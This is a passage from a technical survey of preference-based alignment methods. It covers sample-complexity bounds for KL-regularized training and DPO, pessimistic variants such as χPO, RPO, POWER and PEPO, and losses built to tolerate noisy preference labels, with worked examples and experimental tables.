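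Fast convergence to π* does not imply fast convergence to the highest true reward. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) makes this point for tasks with many steps, where the rewards are known but the effects of actions must be learned from samples. A developer who uses the penalty only to reach the unpenalized optimum must lower β along with the target error, which brings back the slow rate. In Liu's simulations on a small decision problem, the loss fell like 1/√n at first and like 1/n once n was large relative to 1/β².

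At the other extreme, a strong penalty makes the target easy to reach without data. For a single response with a reward between 0 and 1, the untrained reference policy is always within 1/(8β) of the regularized optimum. At β = 1 this gap is at most 0.125, even if the reference policy's true reward is almost 1 below the best possible.

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, asks only whether the response with the highest learned reward is the best one, and ignores the probabilities of all the others. By this measure, the expected loss falls exponentially with the number of comparisons n, so the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy. The proof assumes that the true reward belongs to the fitted class and that, for every reward function in the class, the best response leads all others by some minimum amount. The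 second assumption is strong for text, since changing one unimportant word usually gives a response of almost the same quality. Finding the top response among all possible texts is also impossible in practice, so the result applies better to selection from a short list than to a chatbot.

### Why gains grow slowly while errors shrink quickly

Errors can shrink like 1/√n while attainable gains grow only like √log n, because the two rates describe different quantities. The error is measured against a fixed comparison policy, while the gain is measured from the reference policy to the best policy the data can support. As n grows, a developer can aim for a better comparison policy, but better policies produce rarer responses and magnify reward errors more.

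Suppose the rewards of the reference policy's responses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A policy that picks at random from the top 1% has a coverage coefficient of 100 and gains 2.67. Subtract an error of √(C·e²), with e² = d/n, d = 100 and constants ignored, and the guaranteed gains are:

| Picks from the top | C | Gain without error | n = 100,000 | n = 10 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
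| 10% | 10 | 1.75 | 1.65 | 1.74 |
| 1% | 100 | 2.67 | 2.35 | 2.63 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 3.37 | 2.37 | 3.27 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 3.96 | 0.80 | 3.64 |

In each row, 100 times as much data cuts the error tenfold, consistent with a 1/√n rate. The highest guaranteed gain rises only from 2.37 to 3.64, because each tenfold increase in C adds less than the one before. The best C grows almost in proportion to n, and the gain grows like √log C, so the 1/√n error bound is enough to produce √log n growth in the guaranteed gain.

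The same reasoning explains why two recommendations for choosing N in best-of-N differ. For a fixed comparison policy, the best N in Huang and colleagues' bound is about C · log(1/e), which grows only logarithmically with n. Aouad and colleagues advise raising N in proportion to n because they let the comparison policy improve as data accumulate.

### Are the bounds vacuous for language models?

Taken as numbers, most of these bounds are. One reason is exponential constants. In Nika and colleagues' reward-model bound, the sampling error is multiplied by

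2 + e²ᶠ + e⁻²ᶠ,

where F limits the size of the reward weights. The factor is 9.5 at F = 1 and 22,000 at F = 5. It comes from comparisons with large reward gaps, where the better response nearly always wins and the label reveals little about the size of the gap.

The optimization error e⁻ᵗ/β has a worse constant. In the full theorem, the exponent is not t but t multiplied by

(1/Y) · exp(−1/β − 4(B + 1/β)√Y),

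where Y is the number of possible responses and B limits the size of the policy's weights. With only three responses, B = 1 and β = 0.1, this is about 10⁻³⁸. The policy would need around 10³⁸ steps before the error had to fall noticeably.

The assumption of linear features is another problem. If training changed only the last layer of a model with 4,096 features, the lowest value of DPO's bias plus sampling error would be 1.28 at n = 100,000 and KL = 10, which is above the largest possible loss. Training usually changes billions of weights, and the features change with them. Realizability, the assumption that the true reward belongs to the fitted class, is also hard to defend when annotators disagree and some labels are reversed. Huang and colleagues avoid this assumption by starting from the reward model's measured error, e, but a developer then has to estimate e against true quality.

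Defenders can reply that the constants describe the worst case. Most real comparisons involve responses with moderate reward gaps, so the factor of 22,000 is irrelevant to a typical dataset. Huang and colleagues concede that average squared error may not be the tightest measure of a reward model's quality, which would make their bounds conservative. On this view, the bounds are useful for showing the shape of a tradeoff and for comparing methods.

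The evidence supports the shapes these bounds predict fairly well, but only qualitatively. The best-of-N bound correctly predicts that quality rises and then falls, but it overstates the speed of the fall, at least for the reward models that Gao and colleagues tested in 2022. Between N = 400 and N = 60,000, the term √(N·e²) grows twelvefold. In their fitted formula, the part that lowers quality is proportional to KL, which only doubles over that range. The lower bound of Huang and colleagues shows that some reward models do fail at the faster speed, but a typical one may fail far more slowly. A developer who set N from the bound would stop much too early.

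Rankings of methods deserve more suspicion, because a smaller upper bound can simply reflect a better proof. For example, DPO's supposed advantage on large datasets disappeared once other researchers analysed reward-based methods against the same regularized target. Nika and colleagues call for large-scale experiments to check their comparison.

A ranking of methods is more credible if a lower bound shows that the weaker method must sometimes fail and experiments find the same order. Song and colleagues' result that DPO needs broader coverage than reward-based training comes closest to meeting both conditions, although their experiments did not test the role of coverage directly.

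## Penalizing responses the data say little about

DPO and ordinary reward-based training treat the learned reward as equally reliable for every response. Pessimistic methods instead use a low estimate of a response's reward when the data contain few comparisons relevant to it, so a win by chance raises its value less. Nobody can compute the ideal low estimate for a language model, and the practical methods differ mainly in what they use instead.

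### One comparison that misleads the whole policy

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* contains an example in which plain maximum likelihood fails no matter how many comparisons there are. Each of four responses has two features, and its true reward is a weighted sum of them, with weights of −1 and 0.1.

| Response | Features | True reward |
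| --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

The dataset has n − 1 comparisons of A with B and one of B with C, and only the comparison of B with C gives information about the first weight. C is the better response, but honest raters prefer B 27% of the time. When they do, the fitted first weight rises as far as the fitting procedure allows, and A and B both get higher learned rewards than C and D. A policy that picks the response with the highest learned reward then does at least 1 point worse than D. As n grows, the expected loss approaches about 0.27, and the theorem guarantees that it is at least 0.1 for every n above 1.

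The remedy is to consider every set of weights that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, and to value each policy by the worst of them. For linear rewards this comes to

estimated advantage over a baseline − radius × coverage coefficient,

where the coefficient is the feature-based one, measured from the baseline's feature vector, and the radius shrinks like √(d/n). Take C as the baseline. D's coefficient is about 1, so its penalty shrinks as n grows. For A and B the coefficient is about √n, which cancels the shrinking radius, so their penalty never goes away.

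The pessimistic policy's choice depends heavily on the baseline. The recommended baseline is the most common feature vector in the data, which belongs to B. Measured from B, A is well known, while C and D get the permanent penalty, so the policy always picks A or B. The data barely connect A and B to C and D, so pessimism can only favour whichever pair contains the baseline.

### Why a KL penalty is too weak

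This calculation doesn't carry over directly to neural networks, and the paper suggests regularizing toward the starting model as a practical substitute. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang and colleagues argue that the usual KL penalty works poorly for this. The reward model's possible error grows with C(π), so a pessimistic penalty should too, but KL can stay small while C(π) is very large. With β = 0.1, the KL penalty is only 0.06 for the earlier policy that gives a one-in-10,000 response 10% of the time. For the same policy, a penalty of β(C(π) − 1)/2, which is β times the χ² divergence as Huang and colleagues define it, is 5.

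The two penalties also differ in how far they let the ideal policy move from the reference policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, a KL penalty lets a response become up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as common as under the reference policy. The penalty that Huang and colleagues propose limits the increase to a factor of 1 + 1/β, or 11. Suppose a response has a probability of one in 10,000 under the reference policy, and a reward model wrongly gives it a reward of 1 and every other response 0. The ideal policy produces that response 69% of the time with the KL penalty and less than 0.1% of the time with Huang and colleagues' penalty.

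### How χPO changes the DPO loss

Their method, χPO, adds the χ² penalty to the KL penalty and then follows the same route as DPO. Let u be the probability ratio π(y | x)/π₀(y | x). The combined penalty is β times the average, over the reference policy's responses, of

f(u) = ½(u − 1)² + u log u.

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another can't help, so r − βf′(u) has the same value for every response to a prompt. The derivative f′(u) is u + log u, which gives

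r(x, y) = β(u + log u) + a constant for the prompt.

The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, as it does in DPO, and the loss for one pair is

−log σ(β[(u⁺ + log u⁺) − (u⁻ + log u⁻)]).

χPO makes two changes to DPO. It replaces log u with u + log u, where u is the response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model, and it clips the scaled difference inside σ to twice the reward range. When training has made a response much rarer, u is near 0, so log u and u + log u are almost the same. When training has made a response 20 times as common, log u is about 3 and u + log u is about 23, so χPO reaches a given implicit reward with a much smaller increase in probability.

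The derivation requires the KL part, even though that part doesn't contribute to the pessimism. With the χ² penalty alone, the derivative would be u − 1, which is finite at u = 0. The best policy could then assign some responses zero probability, and the formula would no longer recover their rewards. Any positive weight on the KL part prevents this, and the guarantee is the same for weights up to 1.

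### What the guarantee rests on

The theorem assumes that the reference policy wrote the responses, that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the implicit reward gaps are bounded, and that the model can represent the ideal policy under the combined penalty. Let e be the root-mean-square error of the learned reward gaps on the reference policy's responses, so that e² shrinks like 1/n. Up to constants, χPO falls short of any comparison policy π* by at most

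√(C(π*) · e²) + β · C(π*) + e²/β.

The last term, the harm from overoptimization, contains no coverage coefficient. The learned reward can overrate the trained policy by about √C · e, where C is now the trained policy's own coverage coefficient, but the penalty subtracts about βC/2. The difference, √C · e − βC/2, is at most e²/(2β) for any C. A KL penalty gives no such bound, because C can grow much faster than KL.

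With β = e/√C(π*), all three terms have the same size and the bound is proportional to √(C(π*)/n), so it is a single-policy guarantee. Like the earlier bounds, it contains an exponential constant (here e²ᴿ for rewards between 0 and R) that makes its numerical value useless for planning.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a reward model whose only possible error is swapping the rewards of two rare responses. In a version with n = 1,000, the reference policy gives a safe response, with a reward of 0.5, half of the time. The two rare responses have rewards of 1 and 0, and each appears once in 2,000 draws. All other responses have a reward of 0. There is a 14% chance that the dataset contains neither rare response, in which case the reward model may swap their rewards. If it does, the KL-regularized policy at β = 0.05 gives the bad response 96% of the time, while χPO gives the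 safe response 99% of the time.

That example is limited evidence against KL regularization, because at β = 0.145 the regularized policy recovers and loses only 0.03 compared with the safe response. Huang and colleagues need a more elaborate construction to rule out every β. Rashidinejad and Tian object that the failure depends on changes to the model's scores for responses absent from the data, which gradient training wouldn't make in a problem this simple. But in a real network, all responses share weights, so training does change those scores.

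The guarantee also depends heavily on the Bradley–Terry model. If preferences can form cycles, the natural goal is a policy that no other policy beats on average. Huang and colleagues prove that good coverage of such a policy is not enough in that case. They construct two problems that no method can tell apart, so every method misses the goal by at least a fixed amount on one of them, however much data there is.

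### χPO and DPO on Reddit summaries

The experiments used a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, three runs per setting and GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives win rates against a baseline, with standard errors.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
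| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

At the standard setting, β = 0.05 and one epoch, DPO and χPO perform indistinguishably. χPO does better when the developer trains for too long or sets β too low. In the two-epoch runs, DPO peaked at about half an epoch and then declined, while χPO kept improving before levelling off.

Part of this difference arises because χPO's penalty is stronger at the same β. Its policies did stay closer to the reference in KL, so the methods in each row of the table aren't under equal optimization pressure. Comparing each method's best result is fairer, and there χPO leads by 0.7 points, well within the error. I think the table is good evidence that χPO is less sensitive to bad settings, but not that it reaches higher quality. Training for four epochs at β = 0.05 still lowered its score by 8 points.

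### Adding an imitation loss

A simpler fix is to keep DPO and add a term that raises the probability of the preferred responses. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, call this regularized preference optimization, or RPO:

DPO loss − ηβ log π(y⁺ | x),

where η sets the strength of the imitation. The extra term helps because the DPO loss alone doesn't constrain responses outside the data. If the only label prefers a to b, a policy that gives a and an unseen, worthless response c half of the time each has the lowest possible DPO loss. The imitation loss instead sends all the probability to a.

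Supervised losses of this kind were already in use, but Liu and colleagues derive one from pessimism. They imagine an adversary who picks the reward function, balancing fit to the labels against lowering the policy's reward relative to a baseline. The best policy against this adversary is pessimistic, because the adversary can lower a response's reward with little loss of fit where there are few relevant labels. If the order of the two choices doesn't matter, the adversary can go first, and the policy's best reply is the usual KL-regularized one, with a value of β log Z(x). Substituting DPO's formula for the reward cancels that term and leaves only −β log π on the baseline's responses. Using the preferred responses as the baseline gives RPO.

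The resulting bound shrinks like 1/√n and requires the data to cover only the comparison policy, but swapping the order requires a convexity condition. Roughly, for any two reward functions the model can represent, it must also be able to represent one that does at least as well as their average. Linear rewards satisfy this, but networks of a fixed size generally don't, because averaging the outputs of two networks usually gives a function that no single network of that size computes. Huang and colleagues prove that without convexity the method can lose its single-policy guarantee, and that it fails on the same construction as DPO.

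The theory behind RPO doesn't cover language models, but Liu and colleagues report that the method improved on DPO for two 7-billion-parameter Zephyr models and made the probability of preferred responses fall less. An independent comparison was less favourable.

### When other models wrote the responses

That comparison comes from Rashidinejad and Tian, who wanted a method for datasets that the reference policy didn't produce, where staying close to the reference doesn't guarantee good coverage. Their method, POWER, uses the same adversary as RPO but replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus weighted by 1/(response length). In practice, POWER compares average log-probabilities per token, without a reference policy, and adds a per-token imitation loss.

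In their example of a bad response that wins its only comparison, POWER finds the best available policy at any β, as long as η exceeds about 0.005 at n = 1,000. But in their example of a good model whose best response loses by chance, POWER is more than 0.2 worse than the untrained model. Pessimism doesn't help there because it penalizes rare responses, and the best response is rare in the data.

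For that case they add dynamic labels, which work much like the iterative data smoothing of Zhu and colleagues. Each label starts at the recorded preference and gradually moves toward the value at which it would stop changing the model. Unlike iterative data smoothing, dynamic labels guarantee that on rare pairs the model stays near whatever preference it had before training.

They tested the combination, POWER-DL, on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models with about 7,000 pairs from HelpSteer2 or 61,000 from UltraFeedback. Other models had written the responses in half of the settings, while in the rest the starting model wrote them and a reward model labelled them. SimPO, included for comparison, also uses per-token log-probabilities without a reference policy but has no pessimistic term. The figures are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

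| Method | HelpSteer2, others' responses | HelpSteer2, own responses | UltraFeedback, others' responses | UltraFeedback, own responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 8.0% | 33.4% | 4.8% | 33.4% |
| DPO | 18.5% | 40.9% | 22.5% | 44.2% |
| DPO with imitation loss | 18.3% | 39.9% | 19.1% | 46.0% |
| χPO | 11.1% | 42.1% | 13.2% | 44.3% |
| SimPO | 25.4% | 43.2% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
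| POWER | 29.6% | 43.5% | 23.7% | 46.9% |
| POWER-DL | 31.5% | 47.2% | 27.0% | 49.0% |

χPO matched or slightly beat DPO on the model's own responses, where its assumption about the data holds, and did far worse on responses from other models, where it doesn't. The imitation loss helped in one setting out of four. POWER-DL came first in all four, but it's hard to say how much of this is due to pessimism. SimPO also beat DPO in three settings, and on UltraFeedback's original responses it beat POWER as well. Dynamic labels improved on POWER everywhere, by 2 to 4 points.

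Barla and colleagues pursue the same goal with a different method, PEPO, which splits the dataset into separate parts and trains a small add-on to the model on each, using a slightly more cautious version of the DPO loss. To generate text, PEPO gives each response the lowest probability that any of the trained models assigns to it, then rescales these probabilities. If a response wins a comparison by luck, that comparison is in only one part, so only one model learns from it directly.

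Suppose three such models assign these probabilities, leaving aside a correction that puts them on a common scale:

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest | Rescaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 61% |
| B | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 37% |
| C | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2% |

C won by chance in model 2's data, and the other two models override that result. The method doesn't require knowing which distribution produced the data or estimating any coverage coefficient. For problems with finitely many prompts and responses, Barla and colleagues prove a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover the comparison policy.

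Exact sampling takes extra computation when generating responses. It draws a response from one model and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any model assigns it, divided by that model's own. In the example, the lowest values add up to 0.41, so it takes 2.4 draws on average. The models' probabilities can differ at many more points in a long response, and the number of draws can become impractical. The alternative is to rescale token by token, which only approximates the policy that the theorem describes. Each model also learns from only a fraction of the labels, so Barla and colleagues recommend the smallest ensemble that still guarantees pessimism.

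### Reward-model ensembles and unfamiliar tokens

Ensembles were an early form of pessimism for training with a separate reward model. In 2023, Coste and colleagues trained several reward models and optimized either the lowest of their scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. If the errors of four models were independent and normal, taking the lowest would subtract about one standard deviation on average. The approach still reduced overoptimization with 25% label noise.

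Ensembles offer limited protection because their members' errors aren't independent. Reward models trained on the same comparisons learn from the same chance wins and have the same gaps in their data, so they can all overrate the same unusual response. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, found that overoptimization still occurred with ensembles of four reward models.

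Their own method tries to detect unfamiliar responses directly. The reward model gets a second output, which predicts the next token as it would appear in the reward model's training data. If the policy chooses a token that this output considers impossible, training assigns that choice the lowest possible value. All other choices keep their ordinary value, whereas a KL penalty also discourages well-covered responses that happen to be far from the reference. (A network never predicts a probability of exactly zero, so in practice "impossible" has to mean below some threshold.)

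The check identifies responses on which the reward model is unreliable. Dai and colleagues paired responses produced during training with the initial model's responses to the same prompts, and measured how often the reward model agreed with a gold reward model about which was better. They agreed 75.9% of the time when every token was familiar and 58.1% otherwise, while guessing would give 50%.

In the main test, an 8-billion-parameter gold model relabelled 30,000 pairs to train reward models with 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters. The policy was Alpaca-7B. With most of the other methods, unfamiliar tokens became more common and the gold reward eventually fell. With the new method, unfamiliar tokens stayed rare and the gold reward kept rising, even at KL distances where a KL penalty had already failed. Dai and colleagues note that human preferences vary more than a gold model's, and that a new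 prompt may have no familiar responses. A response can also be unusual as a whole even if every token in it is ordinary.

### What pessimism costs

Pessimism delays improvements that the data already support. In the example with four responses, D is better than C by 0.1, and the comparisons of A with B can be used to estimate this difference because they isolate the same feature. The estimate has a standard error of about 2/√n, so a lower bound two standard errors below it typically stays below zero until n reaches about 1,600. Until then, a pessimistic policy with C as its baseline keeps giving C. The plain method usually picks D much sooner, provided that B lost its one comparison. χPO can also hold back a good response. If the one-in-10,000 response really is the only good one, χPO at β = 0.1 still gives it less than 0.1% of the time, and β would have to fall to about 0.001 before its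 share reached 10%.

A developer also can't find the right β from the preference data. The best value for χPO depends on the coverage and true reward of policies that nobody has evaluated, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose it from data. They offer a default proportional to 1/√n, but the bound on the loss then grows with C(π*) instead of its square root. With C(π*) = 20 and e = 0.05, this raises the bound from about 0.2 to about 1, the whole range of the reward. Held-out pairs don't help much, because they contain as few rare responses as the training pairs do, so the developer has to collect judgments of what the trained model writes.

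The most serious limit of the methods in this section is that they penalize only scarce data, so they don't protect against labelling errors that recur throughout a well-covered part of the data. In the earlier example of a judge that always picks the longer answer, that answer wins 52% of comparisons although most people prefer the shorter one. With 100,000 comparisons, the pessimistic estimate of its win rate is still 51.7%, so the method prefers the wrong answer. Splitting the data doesn't help, because every part contains the same judge's labels. An imitation loss can make the error worse, because it trains the model to copy whichever response was labelled as preferred. Some later methods, such as DPO-COV, therefore combine pessimism with an explicit model of corrupted labels.

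## Loss functions that tolerate wrong labels

Robust losses account for wrong labels, even where data are plentiful, by changing how strongly each label affects the policy. Most assume that labels flip at a constant rate ε. They differ from pessimistic methods, which discount responses that appear in few comparisons.

Nearly all of these losses depend on a preference pair only through its scaled margin z = βΔ, so we can compare their slopes. Let L(z) = log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) be the DPO loss. Its slope toward the recorded label has magnitude σ(−z). Reversing the label changes the loss to L(−z) = L(z) + z.

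### Two corrections that pull in opposite directions

Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's creators, proposed conservative DPO in 2023. It averages the losses for the recorded label and its reverse, weighted by how likely each is to be right:

(1 − ε)L(z) + εL(−z) = L(z) + εz.

The slope is zero where σ(−z) = ε, so the loss has its minimum at z = ln((1 − ε)/ε), or 1.39 at ε = 0.2. Training reduces any margin larger than this, so a single label cannot produce an unlimited margin. IPO's squared loss also prevents unlimited margins.

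Conservative DPO understates real preferences. Suppose 80% of careful annotators prefer response A, and 20% of the labels then flip. A wins 68% of the recorded comparisons, and with enough labels DPO fits 68%. Conservative DPO applies the 20% flip rate a second time and fits 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32, or 61%.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, looked instead for a loss ℓ whose average over random flips equals the DPO loss on the true label. It has to satisfy two equations, one for each possible true label:

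(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = L(z)
(1 − ε)ℓ(−z) + εℓ(z) = L(−z).

Solving them gives robust DPO, or rDPO:

ℓ(z) = [(1 − ε)L(z) − εL(−z)]/(1 − 2ε) = L(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε).

If a response wins a share w of many recorded comparisons, rDPO fits a preference of (w − ε)/(1 − 2ε). In the example, this is (0.68 − 0.2)/0.6 = 80%, which is the true preference.

If a pair has only one label and the model can memorize it, then w = 1 and the formula gives a preference of 133% at ε = 0.2. The loss has no minimum, because the term −εz/(1 − 2ε) keeps falling as z grows. The size of DPO's gradient with respect to z shrinks toward zero, but rDPO's never drops below ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.33 here. This is true for both flipped and correct labels.

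The pushes toward the recorded label show the conflict:

- DPO: σ(−z)
- conservative DPO: σ(−z) − ε
- rDPO: σ(−z) + ε/(1 − 2ε)

Conservative DPO limits memorization but distorts what the model learns from many similar pairs. rDPO removes that distortion but makes the model memorize labels more strongly. Its loss matches the clean-label loss only on average. For a single label with margin z and label-flip rate ε, it varies around that value with a standard deviation of |z|√(ε(1 − ε))/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.67|z| at ε = 0.2 and 2.4|z| at ε = 0.4. Larger margins therefore require more labels for the errors to average out.

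### rDPO's error bound and experiments

For policies whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of d features (before normalization), Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in the learned weights is at most about

(1/(γβ(1 − 2ε))) · √(d/n),

where γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the allowed margins. The shortfall in reward is this error times a coverage factor. To keep the same bound, n has to grow by 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same factor as for counting noisy votes. Removing the bias therefore doesn't recover the information that the flips destroyed.

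The proof assumes that the developer knows ε and that the weights have limited size. The second assumption rules out the unbounded margins that make rDPO risky on memorized pairs. For neural networks, the bound also contains a term that doesn't shrink with more data.

In the main experiment, GPT-2 Large learned to continue IMDb film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the gold reward, and the training set held 10,000 pairs with clear reward gaps. After the researchers flipped 40% of the labels and trained for 1,000 steps, rDPO's average reward was 0.99, the same as DPO's on clean labels. SLiC reached 0.90, ordinary DPO 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82. With a separate reward model and PPO, the average reward was 0.78 for the ordinary loss, 0.87 for the conservative one and 0.94 for the rDPO version.

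rDPO pushes harder on flipped pairs, so this success needs an explanation. For a pattern that all pairs share, such as positive tone, what counts is how much weight flipped labels get relative to correct ones. Once the model favours the better response by z = 2 on every pair, DPO weights a flipped pair 7.4 times as heavily as a correct one. At ε = 0.4, flipped labels then supply 83% of the total weight. Under rDPO the ratio is only 1.4, and their share is 48%. The ratio always stays below (1 − ε)/ε, so correct labels keep the majority however confident the model becomes. The run also made only 1.6 passes over the data, which left little time for memorization.

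A second test used HH-RLHF with its original labels. Chowdhury and colleagues tried ε from 0.1 to 0.4 and kept 0.1, which gave the best accuracy. They then measured how much each method improved the win rate over the starting model.

| Policy | DPO | Conservative DPO | rDPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Large | 22.2% | 18.3% | 24.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 45.8% | 39.2% | 51.2% |

This is some evidence that rDPO helps with natural noise, but the paper gives no error margins for these figures. The best ε was well below 25%, the usual estimate of the share of wrong labels in the dataset. Either that estimate is too high, or real errors don't behave like random flips, or a large ε is itself harmful.

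### Losses that random flips only rescale

A loss is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals a constant K. Under random flips, its average becomes

(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK.

A loss L is symmetric if L(z) + L(−z) is constant, where z is the margin. With a symmetric loss, flipping each label with probability ε shrinks the differences in expected loss between models and adds a constant, but it doesn't change their ranking for any ε below one half, so the developer doesn't need to know ε. The sigmoid loss σ(−z) and the linear loss −z are symmetric. The DPO loss isn't, because L(z) + L(−z) grows with the size of the margin.

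In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) build a method called SymPO on symmetric losses. They prove that the learned reward ranks responses correctly if the data cover every pair and the majority prefers the better response. A correct ranking is enough to make the trained policy better than the reference policy, though not necessarily the best available.

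The sigmoid loss learns slowly from pairs that the model gets badly wrong. The magnitude of its gradient with respect to z is σ(z)σ(−z), which peaks at 0.25 when z = 0 and shrinks on either side. At z = −5 it is 0.007, compared with 0.993 for DPO. Moving such a pair from −5 to 0 takes about 26 times as many updates as with DPO at the same small step size. The slowdown is smaller in practice because every pair starts at z = 0 and reaches −5 only if training on other pairs moves it there.

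The sigmoid loss also discards information about how evenly people are split. Liang and colleagues prove that it always pushes the predicted probability of the majority preference toward 100%, so a 60/40 split and a 95/5 split have the same target, an infinite margin. The guarantee applies to averages over unlimited data, so it doesn't stop a model from memorizing a flipped label, although the loss's small gradient on labels that contradict the model's predictions slows this down.

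Nishimori and colleagues extend the guarantee to asymmetric noise, where the flip rate depends on whether the first or the second response is better. The order of the responses is arbitrary, since swapping them reverses the label. If the first response is better in 80% of pairs, and half the labels in the other 20% are flipped, the noise is equivalent to random flips at a rate of 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%.

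This equivalence holds if the order of the responses doesn't depend on their content, as with a judge who favours whichever answer comes first. It doesn't hold in general for an annotator who favours GPT-4's answers over GPT-3's, another case the paper mentions. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 45% of pairs, and the annotator labels all of these correctly but reverses 40% of the rest. The average flip rate is only 22%, but GPT-4 wins 67% of the recorded comparisons. Even with a symmetric loss, a model that always prefers GPT-4's style then fits the labels better than one that always prefers GPT-3's, although it is right less often.

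The version of *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* published in 2026 reports that SymPO matches or beats earlier robust methods when noise is high.

### Less weight for labels that the model rejects

Liang and colleagues combine the sigmoid loss with DPO. The loss in their method, ROPO, is

(4α/(1 + α)²) · [L(z) + ασ(−z)].

With their usual setting, α = 14, the sigmoid term dominates. The gradient is largest near z = 0, where the model barely favors either response, and falls to a quarter of its maximum when the model strongly favors the response labeled worse. Liang and colleagues keep some of the DPO loss because it fits split preferences less aggressively and may speed up learning from clean pairs.

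The full method also drops the fifth of pairs with the highest loss and generates new responses to replace them. One experiment uses the UltraFeedback test of Mistral-7B described earlier to separate the effect of the loss from that of these steps. The figures are win rates.

| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| ROPO's loss only | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
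| Loss and filtering | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| Full method | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

The loss alone costs 1.4 points without added flips, gains 1.4 at 20% and gains 3.7 at 40%.

Maximizing the likelihood of the noisy labels gives a similar weighting without a special design. If ε is known, the recorded label has probability (1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z), and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. Chowdhury and colleagues criticize this loss because its average over label flips differs from the DPO loss. With plenty of labels, however, its minimum is still correct, so it also recovers the true 80% preference from the recorded 68%. Its gradient shrinks on labels that the model firmly rejects, so the model memorizes them less aggressively than under rDPO. Some methods go further and judge each label separately. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), for example, treats a label as correct,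 reversed or tied.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, start from distributionally robust optimization, which normally prepares a model for the worst mixture of data close to the observed one. They argue that DPO already has this kind of protection against low-quality examples, with β controlling its strength, but not against reversed pairs. Their method, Dr. DPO, minimizes

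−T · log(average of σ(z)^(1/T)),

where the temperature T controls how strongly it discounts high-loss pairs. At T = 1, this is lowest exactly when the average sigmoid loss is lowest, so on a full dataset Dr. DPO and the symmetric loss have the same best policy. As T grows, it approaches ordinary DPO. Despite the name, the formula favours the best nearby mixture of pairs, not the worst. This makes sense for label noise, because a worst-case mixture would give extra weight to high-loss pairs, many of which are mislabelled.

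Later distributionally robust methods address other problems. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) propose two methods for when users' preferences differ from those in the data. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) consider uncertainty only in the preference probabilities. They show that this amounts to DPO with a penalty for overconfidence where the preference signal is weak, and that the method adds almost no computation.

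DPO-COV gives each pair its own noise term. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO*, add an adjustment a ≥ 0 to a pair's margin and charge λa for using it:

minimize L(z + a) + λa.

For λ below 1, the best adjustment a to the margin z is zero if σ(−z) is at most λ. Otherwise, it raises the margin until σ(−(z + a)) = λ. The push is therefore min(σ(−z), λ), which is DPO's push capped at λ. The full method also adds an imitation loss to limit overoptimization and a length penalty.

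The next table compares the losses at three margins, with ε = 0.2 where a loss needs it. The last column is the push at z = −3 divided by the push at z = 3, which shows how much more a label counts when the model's ranking contradicts it than when the ranking matches it. If 20% of labels are flipped, correct labels keep more than half the weight as long as this ratio is below 4.

| Loss | z = −3 | z = 0 | z = 3 | Ratio |
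| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 20 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.15 | – |
| rDPO | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 3.4 |
| Likelihood of noisy labels | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 3.4 |
| Sigmoid loss | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 2.3 |
| DPO-COV's noise term, λ = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.1 |

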